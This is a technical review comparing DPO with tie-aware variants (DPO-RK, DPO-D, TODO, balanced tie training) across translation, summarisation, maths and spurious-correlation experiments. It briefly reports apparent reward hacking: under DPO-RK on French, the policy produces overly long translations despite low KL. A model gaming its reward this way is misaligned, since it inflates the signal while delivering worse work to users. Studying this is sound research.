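| β, French | DPO, clear pairs only | DPO, forced ties added | DPO-RK, ties added | DPO-D, ties added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30.8 / 76.5 | 25.8 / 75.9 | 15.5 / 76.5 | 19.9 / 76.5 |
| 0.5 | 16.7 / 76.2 | 22.0 / 76.3 | 13.3 / 76.6 | 51.9 / 76.1 |
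| 0.7 | 13.8 / 76.4 | 17.0 / 76.3 | 10.9 / 76.5 | 12.8 / 76.6 |
| 1.0 | 12.4 / 76.5 | 11.5 / 76.4 | 11.6 / 76.3 | 10.3 / 76.6 |
| 1.5 | 10.7 / 76.5 | 6.3 / 76.3 | not listed | not listed |

Forced ties raised KL at β = 0.5 and 0.7 and lowered it at the other β values. The scores were so close that forced ties barely reduced performance and the tie-aware losses barely improved it. Ordinary DPO with forced ties had the best COMET scores at low KL. At β = 1.2 it scored 86.5 with a KL of 8.5, while ordinary DPO on clear pairs reached the same score only at a KL of 10.7 and DPO-RK never scored above 86.1.

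DPO-RK has another problem on French. At β = 1.0, its translations are 1.5 times as long as the human ones and its COMET score of 85.1 is slightly below the reference policy's 85.4, yet its KL is only 11.6. Chen and colleagues suggest that a large KL is a good indicator of reward hacking, but a small KL evidently does not rule it out.

### Summarisation curves

Here each cell gives KL and then the win rate against human-written summaries, in per cent. The reference policy wins 37.5%.

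| β | DPO, clear pairs only | DPO, forced ties added | DPO-RK, ties added | DPO-D, ties added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60.3 / 70.3 | 35.4 / 63.3 | 62.6 / 67.2 | 82.4 / 64.8 |
| 0.1 | 26.8 / 62.5 | 17.2 / 57.4 | 40.5 / 67.6 | 54.1 / 71.5 |
| 0.3 | 10.0 / 63.7 | 4.5 / 58.6 | 12.5 / 68.0 | 22.5 / 68.8 |
| 0.5 | 5.8 / 59.0 | 7.6 / 57.8 | 6.2 / 65.6 | 9.9 / 67.2 |
| 0.7 | 3.8 / 57.8 | 2.9 / 55.9 | 4.3 / 61.7 | 6.8 / 64.8 |

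Forced ties lowered ordinary DPO's win rate by 1 to 7 points at every β tested both with and without them. Part of this drop occurs because the policy stays closer to the reference. With forced ties and β = 0.3, the policy has a win rate of 58.6% at a KL of 4.5, which is about what ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs achieves at the same KL.

DPO-RK and DPO-D both drifted further than ordinary DPO on clear pairs at every shared β, the opposite of what happened on Chinese. This is consistent with their losses, which have larger gradients than DPO's on clear pairs once the margin has begun to grow. Ties make up only 15% of the data here, so they do less to pull the policy back. A developer who switched from DPO to DPO-D on data like these without changing β would get more drift.

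Until drift gets large, the tie-aware losses give higher win rates than ordinary DPO at the same KL divergence from the reference policy. At a KL of about 6, the win rate is 65.6% for DPO-RK and 59.0% for ordinary DPO. At a KL of about 10, it is 67.2% for DPO-D and 63.7% for ordinary DPO. Above a KL of 50 the advantage disappears, and the best win rate is 71.5% for both DPO-D and ordinary DPO.

With 256 summaries, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so no single gap is decisive. Two runs that appear to use the same data, loss and β had win rates of 55.5% and 57.4%. However, all eight tie-aware runs with a KL below 25 had win rates between 61.7% and 68.8%, while the three ordinary DPO runs in that range had win rates between 57.8% and 63.7%. A consistent gap is harder to attribute to chance, even though all the runs share one set of test posts.

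### Does a tie hold the policy in place?

Chen and colleagues attribute the reduced drift to the ideal policy keeping the reference policy's probability ratio between two tied answers. They regard this constraint as a form of regularisation. If half the training pairs are ties, the policy must keep the reference ratio on that half.

But the constraint fixes only the ratio. Both probabilities can rise a hundredfold or fall to almost nothing without changing it. To see what this means for KL, treat the tied pair as one group and every other answer as a group of its own. KL then splits exactly into two parts:

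KL = (KL between the group totals) + π(pair) · (KL within the pair).

Here π(pair) is the total probability that the policy gives to the two tied answers. Keeping the reference ratio makes the second part zero but leaves the first unrestricted.

Suppose the reference policy produces only three translations of a sentence, A, B and C, with equal probability. A is "The bank will not raise rates", which is correct, and C is "The bank will raise rates", which is wrong. Training gives A a margin of 2 over C at β = 0.5, so their log-ratios differ by 4 and A becomes exp(4), or about 55, times as likely as C. With that ratio fixed, the policy's drift from the reference depends on the probability it gives B.

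| Translation B | A | B | C | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training pair includes it, and it keeps its probability | 65.5% | 33.3% | 1.2% | 0.40 |
| "The bank will increase rates", a tie with C | 96.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.92 |
| "The bank won't increase rates", a tie with A | 49.5% | 49.5% | 0.9% | 0.36 |

A tie between the two wrong translations more than doubles the KL, because the policy has to move away from both. A tie between the two correct ones reduces it slightly. In both cases the policy keeps the reference ratio exactly. The larger drift is desirable here, since the reference policy was wrong two thirds of the time.

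The ratio argument therefore does not show that ties reduce KL in general. Whether they do depends partly on which answers tie, and the translation ties could come from any part of the quality range.

If the argument is right, regularisation should also increase with the share of ties in the data, and Chen and colleagues say this is why the effect is stronger in translation than in summarisation. The tables support this for Chinese. For French, where ties also make up half the pairs, the change in KL at equal β ranges from −41% to +32%. For summarisation it ranges from −55% to +31%, although a much smaller share of the pairs are ties. The French results may be erratic because the data set is tiny.

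A more likely explanation is that the policy uses the same parameters for every prompt. Suppose the clear pairs teach it to favour longer translations. Training on a tie between a long and a short translation would weaken that preference on other sentences too. Ties could therefore reduce drift well beyond the tied pairs, but only if the tied responses differ in something the policy has wrongly learned to favour.

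### A higher β or less training

The summarisation results suggest that ties do more than restrain the policy, which raising β could also do. Between β = 0.3 and 0.7, ordinary DPO drifts less but also wins less often, and its win rate stays several points below that of the tie-aware losses at similar KL.

On Chinese the question is open, because the sweep for ordinary DPO stops at β = 1.55, where KL is still 29.0, and doesn't show how it would score at a KL of 12. Reaching that KL might take a very large β, perhaps around 8 if each doubling of β kept cutting KL by about 30%, the rate between 0.7 and 1.55. Ordinary DPO's BLEURT score was still rising with β when the sweep ended at 67.1, level with the best tie-aware runs. Where the curves overlap, neither method is consistently ahead. At a KL of about 48, DPO-RK scores 66.9 and ordinary DPO 66.5, but at about 29 ordinary DPO scores 67.1 and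 DPO-RK 66.9. On French, where the sweep goes far enough, ordinary DPO at β = 1.5 has about the same KL and BLEURT score as the best tie-aware runs.

Training for fewer updates could also limit drift without ties. In translation, adding ties doubled the number of pairs, and therefore the number of updates in one pass over the data, so shorter training does not explain why the runs with ties drifted less. The extra updates may explain why ties raised KL in the two French settings. With four pairs per batch, one pass over the French clear pairs takes at most about 200 updates, and the learning rate is still warming up for the first 150. The run with ties trains for much longer at the full rate.

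Stopping ordinary DPO early could still give a better trade-off between drift and quality. In the run on Chinese clear pairs at β = 0.7, the weights levelled off after about 500 batches while the margins kept growing, so later updates may have added more drift than quality. The published curves show only the end of each run. Measuring KL and task scores at intermediate checkpoints would take little compute and show whether stopping early helps.

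Forced ties may also act like a lower learning rate. Ties with unpredictable winners keep the gradients large, so RMSProp's rescaling shrinks the steps from the clear pairs. Running ordinary DPO at several learning rates would test this.

### Separating the ties from the loss

Compared with ordinary DPO, the tie-aware runs add tied pairs and change the loss on clear pairs. Running DPO-RK and DPO-D on clear pairs alone would separate the two effects, but the tables include no such runs.

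The existing results fill most of this gap for DPO-D. With ν = 1 and no ties, DPO-D has the same objective as ordinary DPO at half the β, apart from a factor of two that RMSProp largely removes. Changing β only moves a method along its own curve, so DPO-D without ties should have the same curve as ordinary DPO on clear pairs. Any difference between that curve and the curve for DPO-D with ties must then come from the ties or from noise.

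On Chinese, DPO-D with ties at β = 1.0 has a KL of 10.1 and a BLEURT score of 67.0, compared with 51.0 and 66.5 for ordinary DPO on clear pairs at β = 0.5. The comparisons at β = 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 show the same pattern, with KL falling by 57% to 76%. These comparisons are the paper's best evidence that ties themselves can reduce drift.

For summaries, the same comparison is possible at three settings.

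| β for DPO / DPO-D | DPO, clear pairs only | DPO-D, ties added |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 / 0.05 | 97.0 / 67.9 | 82.4 / 64.8 |
| 0.05 / 0.1 | 60.3 / 70.3 | 54.1 / 71.5 |
| 0.1 / 0.2 | 26.8 / 62.5 | 39.2 / 66.0 |

KL from the reference policy falls in two comparisons and rises in one, so ties have no consistent effect on drift here. DPO-D's advantage at low KL is a higher win rate for the same amount of drift, and if this advantage is real, it must come from the ties.

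When trained only on clear pairs, DPO-RK is DPO with a fixed offset of log 3, which no setting of β in ordinary DPO can reproduce. This offset might improve the trade-off between win rate and KL even without ties in the training data, especially on summaries, where 85% of the training pairs are clear. A sweep over β with DPO-RK on those clear pairs would show how much of its 6-point lead at a KL of 6 comes from the offset.

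## Task scores and win rates

Less drift is useful only if the model also does its task well. In the first version of their paper, Chen and colleagues claimed only that their tie-aware losses avoid the drop in performance that forced ties cause in ordinary DPO. In the NeurIPS version, they report that DPO-RK and DPO-D outperform DPO in translation and mathematics. *TODO* makes a similar claim for general chat models.

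### Translations on which metrics disagree

The new translation test uses the Chinese-to-English part of ALMA-R-Preference. For each source sentence, it has a translation by GPT-4, another by a smaller translation model, and a human reference. The preferences come from automatic metrics. Chen and colleagues treat two translations as tied if the metrics rank them differently.

Suppose one translation scores 0.90 on the first metric and 0.82 on the second, while another scores 0.84 and 0.91. Each translation is clearly better on one metric, so this tie reflects a trade-off. In the earlier translation experiments, tied translations had nearly equal scores on a single metric.

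Chen and colleagues trained DPO on clear pairs alone, and DPO-RK and DPO-D on both clear and tied pairs. They ran each method at β = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and compared the best results. They report that training with ties improved performance on every metric.

A plausible explanation is that training on ties makes the policy less likely to improve on one metric at the other's expense. If one metric gives higher scores to literal translations and the other to free ones, a policy trained only on clear pairs may still learn to translate literally, because literal translations happened to win more of the pairs on which the metrics agreed. Ties between literal and free translations would weaken that tendency.

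Sweeping over β makes the comparison fairer than using a single setting, but the same five values cover different effective ranges for the two methods. At ν = 1, DPO-D treats clear pairs as ordinary DPO does at half the β, so its sweep from 0.1 to 0.9 corresponds to 0.05 to 0.45 for DPO. If the best setting for this task is near 0.05 in DPO's units, only DPO-D was tested near it. Also running DPO at β = 0.05 would show whether the missing value put DPO at a disadvantage.

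Reporting the best of several runs also favours whichever side has more runs. If β made no difference and the scores varied only by chance, the best of five runs would be about 1.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of ten about 1.5. DPO had five runs, and the two tie-aware methods had ten between them. This advantage is small, but it matters if the gains are also small.

### Mathematics problems that the model already solves

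The mathematics test uses GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with numerical answers. Chen and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba that solves 70.9% of the test problems. They sampled eight solutions to each training problem and, whenever all eight were correct, chose two at random as a tied pair.

They trained for one epoch at a range of β values. In testing, the model always generated its most probable next token, and a solution counted as correct only if the right number followed "####", which marks the final answer in GSM8K.

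Chen and colleagues report better performance with DPO-RK and DPO-D, which they attribute to "higher preservation of correctness". Under this explanation, preference training can break solutions that already worked, and ties make this happen less often.

Preservation matters a great deal when the starting model is already good. Suppose ordinary DPO keeps 95% of the solved problems and learns to solve 20% of the others. Its score is then

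0.709 × 0.95 + 0.291 × 0.20 = 73.2%.

If ties raised the share of solved problems that the model keeps to 97%, its score would be 74.6%. To gain as much from the unsolved problems, it would have to solve almost 25% of them instead of 20%.

Training on clear pairs gives the model little protection here. If a clear pair consists of a correct and an incorrect solution, a problem whose eight sampled solutions are all correct has no clear pairs and drops out of the training data unless tied pairs are included. These are mostly problems that the model rarely gets wrong. If each solution has a 95% chance of being correct, all eight are correct 66% of the time, compared with 6% of the time if the chance is 70%.

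Suppose a problem asks how many eggs remain if someone buys three boxes of twelve and breaks five. One solution calculates 36 − 5 = 31 and stops, while another also checks the result. If solutions with a check tend to win on harder problems, a model trained with DPO may learn to add checks everywhere, including on easy problems, where the extra step can introduce an error. Training on a tie between the two egg solutions counteracts that tendency.

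The tie loss constrains only the relative probability of the two correct solutions, so it does not directly keep either from becoming less likely. A likelihood term like the one in the Llama 3 recipe would directly discourage that drop. Comparing the two losses on the same easy problems would show whether the tie itself matters or whether the model just needs continued training on those problems.

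DPO can make a model worse at mathematics. *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) applied DPO to three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. With randomly selected training pairs, accuracy on MATH, a set of harder problems, fell from 55.3% to 54.5%, from 65.2% to 64.1%, and from 76.2% to 75.3%. The same training raised accuracy on GSM8K by 0.6 to 0.8 points, although the models could still have failed some problems they had previously solved.

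Ties may preserve GSM8K scores partly by preserving the answer format. The unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 71.9% in that paper, slightly more than the 70.9% that Chen and colleagues report for a model twice its size. Different prompts could explain this, as could the strict scoring rule, under which a correct number counts as wrong if the hash marks are missing. Counting format errors separately from wrong numbers would show how much of the benefit reflects mathematical ability.

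In the experiments with the smaller Qwen models, GSM8K scores for DPO on random pairs had a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.5 points across five random seeds. If the 3-billion-parameter model's scores vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. A one-point gain from one run of each method would therefore be weak evidence that one method is better, though the same gain at every β would be more convincing.

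*Beyond Pairs* (2026) tests a different way of handling ties on GSM8K. Its method, GraphDPO, samples several solutions to a problem and compares every correct one with the incorrect ones, but never compares two correct solutions. Starting from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, GraphDPO scored 92.42%, or 92.75% when training also used the known solution. The gap between GraphDPO and the strongest alternative was about 14 times the pooled standard deviation, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain it.

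The paper attributes GraphDPO's advantage over two ranking methods, PRO and LiPO, to the arbitrary order they impose on tied solutions. This supports the case against forcing an order on ties, although the methods may differ in other ways. It is not evidence for a tie term, because GraphDPO never trains two correct solutions to have equal rewards. When all the solutions to a problem are correct, GraphDPO has nothing to compare, so it leaves out the pairs that Chen and colleagues add.

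### TODO on general benchmarks

The *TODO* experiments used Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, both already fine-tuned on a large set of conversations. Each training set had 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, of which 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% were ties. The researchers trained models with TODO and with ordinary DPO for three passes, using the same settings for both, including β = 0.01. Ordinary DPO treated one answer in each tied pair as the winner.

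The table gives the average score on six multiple-choice benchmarks that test reasoning, common sense and general knowledge. Before preference training, the Mistral model scored 69.3 and the Llama model 71.1.

| Share of ties | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama, DPO | Llama, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.2 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
| 10% | 70.6 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| 20% | 70.8 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
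| 30% | 65.6 | 67.4 | 70.5 | 71.1 |

TODO beat DPO in all eight comparisons, but its biggest lead, 4.8 points, came from training without ties. Including ties changed the TODO score by less than 0.2 points in five of six cases and lowered it by 3.7 points in the sixth, the Mistral model with 30% ties. TODO's offset may help on clear pairs, but there is no sign in these results that ties improve benchmark performance.

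The Mistral results are also erratic. Adding 10% forced ties raised ordinary DPO's score by more than four points, which is hard to explain as an effect of bad labels. Three of the eight Mistral runs scored well below the starting model and the other five scored above it, so the training may have been unstable. The researchers took their settings from earlier work and did not tune β for each method. A DPO run that loses three points against its starting model might do better with a higher β or a lower learning rate.

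Preference training of either kind hardly changed Llama's average score, with the best TODO run scoring 0.07 points higher than the starting model. This isn't surprising, because these benchmarks use the probability a model gives to each option, not the answers it writes. They are better at detecting damage from preference training than at measuring whether people would like the model's responses.

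### TODO on preference tests

The researchers also tested how often each model's implicit reward favoured the better answer in a clear pair. TODO had to give a win a higher probability than both a loss and a tie. At its main setting of α = 0.5, a tie is never the most likely outcome, so TODO passes whenever the reward margin is positive. DPO's test has the same requirement, so the comparison is fair.

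On RewardBench, TODO scored higher than DPO with both models and at every share of ties, by an average of 1.7 points. All of this lead comes from one of the five categories, "Prior", which consists of pairs from older preference data sets. TODO was ahead there by an average of 8.8 points, so it may have learned something useful for those data sets. Averaged over the other four categories, which cover chat, safety and reasoning, each method was ahead in four of the eight comparisons and the mean difference was close to zero.

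Another experiment compared several methods on Mistral, using data from UltraFeedback and human votes from Chatbot Arena. The Arena pairs cover 96 languages, and 17% of them are ties, the natural rate in that data. The table shows accuracy on 1,500 test pairs and scores on MT Bench, a set of open-ended conversations that GPT-4o graded.

| Training data | DPO, accuracy | TODO, accuracy | DPO, MT Bench | TODO, MT Bench |
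|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, no ties | 76.4% | 77.2% | 5.94 | 5.85 |
| UltraFeedback, 20% ties | 75.0% | 76.4% | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Chatbot Arena, no ties | 77.5% | 76.8% | 5.50 | 5.52 |
| Chatbot Arena, 17% ties | 76.3% | 78.5% | 5.71 | 5.83 |

When the data included ties, TODO did better than DPO on both accuracy and MT Bench. But a developer who uses DPO can drop the ties, so the more useful comparison is between DPO without ties and TODO with them. On UltraFeedback, the two have identical accuracy and their MT Bench scores differ by 0.02. On Chatbot Arena, TODO's accuracy is 1.0 percentage point higher and its MT Bench score is 0.33 points higher.

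The Arena result is better evidence for using ties, especially since people supplied the labels, but it could still be noise. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.1 points. TODO's MT Bench score on UltraFeedback without ties also varied, from 5.85 at α = 0.1 to 5.44 at α = 0.2 and 5.73 at α = 0.5. A small change in one setting should not have such an irregular effect, so differences of 0.3 or 0.4 may mean little. The paper reports no repeated runs or error bars.

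The choice of judge may also matter. In an earlier comparison, GPT-4 Turbo gave TODO higher MT Bench scores than DPO on every UltraFeedback training set, including the one without ties. In the table, GPT-4o scores DPO higher when the training set has no ties, and using TODO's score at α = 0.5 would widen the gap. Among the Mistral models trained with TODO, GPT-4 Turbo gave its highest score to the one trained without ties, while GPT-4o gave its highest to the one trained with 20% ties.

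The comparison also included KTO, SimPO and ODPO. ODPO needs the two responses in each pair to have different scores, so the researchers tested it only on UltraFeedback without ties, where its 76.8% accuracy and MT Bench score of 5.95 were close to those of ordinary DPO. On UltraFeedback with ties, TODO's accuracy was 76.40% and SimPO's was 76.35%, a difference of less than one of the 1,500 test pairs. On UltraFeedback without ties, SimPO had the highest accuracy of any method, at 77.8%, but the lowest MT Bench score.

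### The amount of training data

The *TODO* design puts ties at a disadvantage in one respect, because the total stays at 20,000 pairs and every tie replaces a clear pair. With 20% ties, TODO learned from 16,000 clear pairs and 4,000 ties, yet matched ordinary DPO trained on 20,000 clear pairs. A developer who collected that mixture and dropped the ties would have only 16,000 pairs to train on.

This could mean that 4,000 ties are as useful as 4,000 clear pairs, or that the model had already learned most of what it could from 16,000 clear pairs. Training ordinary DPO on only those 16,000 would distinguish the two explanations, and it is the most important comparison for someone deciding whether to keep ties.

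In their translation experiments with BLOOMZ, Chen and colleagues instead added ties to an unchanged set of clear pairs. This is closer to a developer's actual choice, but the runs with ties also had more data and more updates. A useful control would train on the clear pairs alone for the same number of updates. Another would replace the ties with as many extra clear pairs as the same effort could collect. In the GSM8K test, however, collecting tied pairs takes almost no extra work, because the developer has already sampled and checked eight solutions to find the clear ones.

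### How a win rate counts ties

MT Bench and automatic translation metrics grade each answer separately, so equal answers cause no difficulty. A win rate compares a model's answers with an opponent's. If the judge finds some of them equally good, the win rate depends on how the researchers handle those ties.

Suppose two trained models, A and B, each face the same starting model on 100 prompts.

| Model | Wins | Ties | Losses | Ties count as half a win | Ties left out | Only wins count |
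|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 20 | 35 | 55% | 56.3% | 45% |
| B | 30 | 50 | 20 | 55% | 60% | 30% |

A and B have equal win rates if researchers count each tie as half a win. B's win rate is higher if they exclude ties, and A's is much higher if they divide wins by all 100 comparisons, including ties.

To see why, let W, T and L be the shares of wins, ties and losses. The first two win rates are

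ties as half a win: 1/2 + (W − L)/2

ties left out: 1/2 + (W − L)/(2(1 − T)).

Leaving out ties, instead of counting each as half a win, divides a model's lead over 50% by 1 − T, where T is the fraction of comparisons that are ties. The lead doubles with 50% ties and becomes five times as large with 80% ties.

Excluding ties raises Model B's win rate but doesn't strengthen the evidence for its lead. The win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points when ties count as half a win, and 6.9 points when only the 50 decisive comparisons count. Model B's lead is about 1.4 standard errors in both cases.

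This matters for tie-aware training because a model that stays close to its starting point should produce more answers that a judge cannot distinguish from the originals. Leaving out ties would make its improvement look larger than that of a model that changed more, while counting only wins would make it look smaller. Reporting wins, losses and ties lets readers calculate whichever rate they prefer.

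Requiring the judge to pick a winner does not fully avoid the problem. If the judge chooses at random between equal answers, the expected win rate is the same as when ties count as half-wins, but the measured rate is noisier. In the example, the standard error for model B rises from 3.5 to 5 points. If the judge tends to pick the longer answer when undecided, the win rate will also favour the model that writes longer answers.

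The summarisation experiments by Chen and colleagues are of this kind. PairRM scores each comparison on a continuous scale, so exact ties almost never occur. The experiments also compared each model's summaries with human-written ones rather than the reference policy's, so a model could not produce more ties just by staying close to its starting point.

Liu and colleagues reported a win rate of 55.8% for their correction, excluding ties and refusals. If 30% of the judgements had been ties, for example, counting each tie as half a win would have lowered the rate to 54.1%.

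### Repeating and using the methods

TODO and DPO-RK are the same loss, so each set of experiments is a check on the other, though only a partial one because the studies used different models, data and definitions of a tie. In both, the loss usually did better than ordinary DPO when the two were trained on the same data with ties. The results are less consistent on whether keeping ties is better than dropping them.

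Both papers have public code, and *TODO* also released its Arena training data. The GSM8K test would be a good one to repeat because it uses a small model and a single pass over the data, and needs no judge to score the answers. Repeating it with several seeds would show whether the gains are larger than chance variation.

Outside DPO, VideoReward and *Reward Lightning* also use the Rao–Kupper loss. DPO developers have less reason to switch to it if dropping ties works about as well. The 2026 recipe for rubric-based self-play still removes pairs with equal scores before training.

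## Tied pairs with balanced labels under the ordinary loss

A developer can also train on ties without changing the loss. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, add tied pairs to the clear pairs, label each tie in a random direction or in both directions, and run ordinary DPO. They call this tie training. Their contribution is an account of how it affects spurious features, such as length, that correlate with better answers in training without making them better. The training signal is not new, since Davidson's tie term at ν = 1 gives the same objective at twice the β.

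If longer answers are usually better in the training data, a policy can fit the labels partly by favouring length. The problem doesn't show up on ordinary test sets because the same correlation holds there. It appears when the correlation no longer holds, for example when users start asking questions that need short answers.

### How a spurious feature gains weight

The analysis uses a log-linear policy, in which an answer's probability is proportional to exp(θ · φ). Here φ is a fixed list of the answer's features and θ is the list of weights that training adjusts. Some features are causal, meaning that they determine quality, and the rest are spurious. The reward margin is then a weighted sum of feature differences. With accuracy as the only causal feature and length as the only spurious one,

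d = w_a · Δa + w_l · Δl.

Δa and Δl are the first answer's accuracy and length minus the second's, and each w is β times the change in that feature's weight from the reference policy. DPO and reward model training both become logistic regression on these differences, and Moya and colleagues show that their results carry over to reward model training.

To solve for the weights, they assume that margins stay close to zero. The DPO loss there is approximately (d − 2)²/8 plus a constant, so training acts like least squares with a target margin of 2 for every clear pair. Scale both features so that their average squared difference is 1. Let m_a and m_l be the winner's average lead in accuracy and length, and let ρ be the average of Δa · Δl. The best weights satisfy

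w_a + ρ · w_l = 2m_a

ρ · w_a + w_l = 2m_l,

which gives

w_l = 2(m_l − ρ · m_a) / (1 − ρ²).

Length can gain weight in two ways. The first is mean bias. If winners are longer on average, m_l is positive and DPO starts to favour length at the first update. The second is correlation leakage. If length differences correlate with accuracy differences, ρ is nonzero and length gets some weight even when winners are not longer than losers on average. In this two-feature case, a positive ρ makes the leakage term negative, which offsets some of the mean bias.

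Suppose m_a = 0.25, m_l = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5. The formulas give w_a = 0.4 and w_l = 0.2, so two units of length count as much as one unit of accuracy. If one answer scores 0.3 higher on accuracy than another but is 1 unit shorter, its margin is 0.12 − 0.20 = −0.08, and the policy ranks the less accurate answer higher.

### Why more data does not remove it

The weights depend only on averages over the source of the data. More pairs from the same source give more precise estimates of m_a, m_l and ρ but don't change their true values. Moya and colleagues therefore split the policy's shortfall after deployment into two parts. The estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs. The error from the change in correlations does no harm as long as longer answers remain better, but collecting more of the same data cannot remove it.

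Under the theorem, spurious weights are "generically" nonzero, but there is an important exception. If judges follow the Bradley–Terry model and consider only causal features, and the policy can detect all of those features, then DPO with unlimited data recovers the judges' own weights, which are zero for length. In the example, if the feature differences follow a normal distribution, such judges would produce m_l = ρ · m_a = 0.125, and the two routes would cancel exactly.

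A value of 0.2 therefore needs another cause. The judges may favor longer answers, or the policy may detect accuracy only imperfectly, in which case length helps it predict the winner. Both seem likely in real preference data, so the warning about more data is still reasonable, even though correct labels do not always lead to spurious weights.

### What balanced ties add

Now add ties between equally accurate answers of different lengths. Each has Δa = 0, and balanced labels make the average Δl zero. The ties therefore add nothing to the winner's average lead on either feature. They add only to the average squared length difference. If ties make up a share t of the data and their average squared length difference is s², the weight on length becomes

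w_l = 2(m_l − ρ · m_a) / (1 + k − ρ²), where k = t · s² / (1 − t).

Ties change only the denominator. In the paper's terms, they add curvature along the spurious direction, so the loss rises more steeply as the weight on length, w_l, moves away from zero. Ties affect the accuracy weight only through w_l. The accuracy weight equals 2m_a − ρ · w_l, so it rises as w_l falls. The table continues the example with s² = 4, so tied answers typically differ in length by twice as much as the answers in clear pairs.

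| Share of ties | Accuracy weight | Length weight | Margin of the accurate but short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| 10% | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

For several spurious features with equal variance λ in the clear pairs and s² in the ties, Moya and colleagues prove that the spurious weights shrink to at most a fraction

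(1 − t)λ / [(1 − t)λ + t · s²]

of their former size. With s² five times λ and 30% ties, this is 0.32. In simulations with five causal and five spurious features, the learned weights followed the formula closely.

The proof assumes fixed features, small margins and ties that match exactly on every causal feature. It also needs a regularity condition, which for equal variances means that adding ties must not increase the combined effect of mean bias and leakage. When there are several spurious features, the guarantee covers only the worst change in correlations of a given size, so a particular change could still do more damage than it would without the ties.

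Exact equality on the causal features matters less in practice. In simulations where tied answers differed slightly on these features, with a variance of 0.1 compared with 5 for the spurious ones, the spurious weights still fell sharply, though the causal weights also fell slightly.

The balance of the labels matters more. Moya and colleagues warn that labelling ties in a single direction introduces bias. In the example, suppose ties make up 30% of the data and each has a length difference of 2. If the longer answer wins 60% of the ties, the weight on length is 0.20, the same as without ties. If the longer answer wins every tie, the weight on length rises to 0.76 and the weight on accuracy falls to 0.12, although the margins are then too large for the approximation to be precise.

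The 60% figure matches the length preference the policy learned from the clear pairs. Labels split 60 to 40 have a target margin of log 1.5, or about 0.4, and a policy with a length weight of 0.2 already gives the longer answer a margin of 0.4. Unevenly labelled ties help only if their labels favour the longer answer less strongly than the policy already does.

### Neural networks and hotel choices

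Real models do not have separate causal and spurious features, so Moya and colleagues tested a more realistic case. They gave each simulated answer a hidden quality, generated causal and spurious features from it, and passed all the features through a fixed random network. A second network then learned to score the output. One shortcut feature had noise of 0.15, compared with 1.0 for the causal features, so it predicted quality very well during training.

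When the researchers reversed the correlation, the network trained on clear pairs chose the better answer only about 25% of the time, even as the training set grew to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70%, and accuracy on ordinary test pairs did not fall. The ties had little visible effect in small training sets, where estimation error was still the larger problem.

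A second measure shows that much of the reliance remained. It is the accuracy on pairs where the spurious features agree with quality minus the accuracy on pairs where they conflict. In runs with 50,000 pairs, ties reduced this gap from about 0.7 to 0.45. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the network with the 0.45 gap was right on at most 55% of the conflicting pairs.

The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and made-up hotel descriptions. A hotel's value to the user depended on its price, distance, star rating and amenities. Seven other details (street number, floor, building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees) had no effect on its value but correlated with it almost perfectly in the training data. The researchers removed this correlation in one test set and reversed it in another, so that the better hotels there had older buildings and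 smaller lobbies.

They trained on 5,000 clear pairs, either alone or with about 2,100 ties between hotels of nearly equal value. In an informative tie, one hotel had the best possible spurious details and the other the worst, and the winner was chosen at random. In an uninformative tie, the details followed the hotels' values as usual, so two nearly equal hotels also looked alike.

| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
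|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| 30% ties, none informative | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| 30% ties, a tenth of them informative | 90.8% | 84.1% | 81.7% |
| 30% ties, a quarter of them informative | 89.4% | 83.4% | 83.2% |
| 30% ties, all informative | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Informative ties raised accuracy on the reversed test by 22.5 points without lowering accuracy on the original test. With 2,000 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of about one point or less, so the gain is too large to be due to chance in which test pairs were chosen. In a separate sweep with five random seeds, 10% ties raised accuracy from 64.1% to 75.5%, and 50% ties raised it to 86.4%.

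More than half the gain also appeared with uninformative ties, which is harder to explain with the theory. Moya and colleagues suggest that random labels on nearly equal hotels act as a weak general regulariser. The runs with ties also had more training data. Adding 2,100 clear pairs instead would show whether the extra data matters, though extra clear pairs did not help in the neural-network experiment.

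It is also odd that the model trained on informative ties did better with the correlation reversed than with it removed. A model that only relied less on spurious details should do at least as well with the correlation removed. This model may have learned a slight preference for shabby-looking hotels, or the design of the ties may be responsible. Each informative tie moves all seven details together, so it penalises only their combined weight. A model could keep that combined weight small by giving lobby size a positive weight and staff size a negative one. The two weights would cancel when all the details move together, as in the reversed test, but would add noise if the details varied separately.

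### Choosing the ties with the largest margins

The policy learns nothing from a tie whose margin is already zero. In a follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026), Moya, Matlia and colleagues ask which ties are worth including when a developer can train on only some of them.

When a tied pair has balanced labels, the gradient of its average loss with respect to the margin m is ½ tanh(m/2), which grows with the margin and approaches one half.

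A tie can push the policy strongly but in an unhelpful direction. The researchers measure reliance on spurious features by spurious energy, the average squared contribution of those features to the margin. For a log-linear policy, they derive how much a small weight on one tie would lower this energy. The reduction equals the strength of the push multiplied by a factor for how well its direction opposes the current reliance, after allowing for how the rest of the policy readjusts. For some ties this value is negative, so adding weight to them would increase spurious energy.

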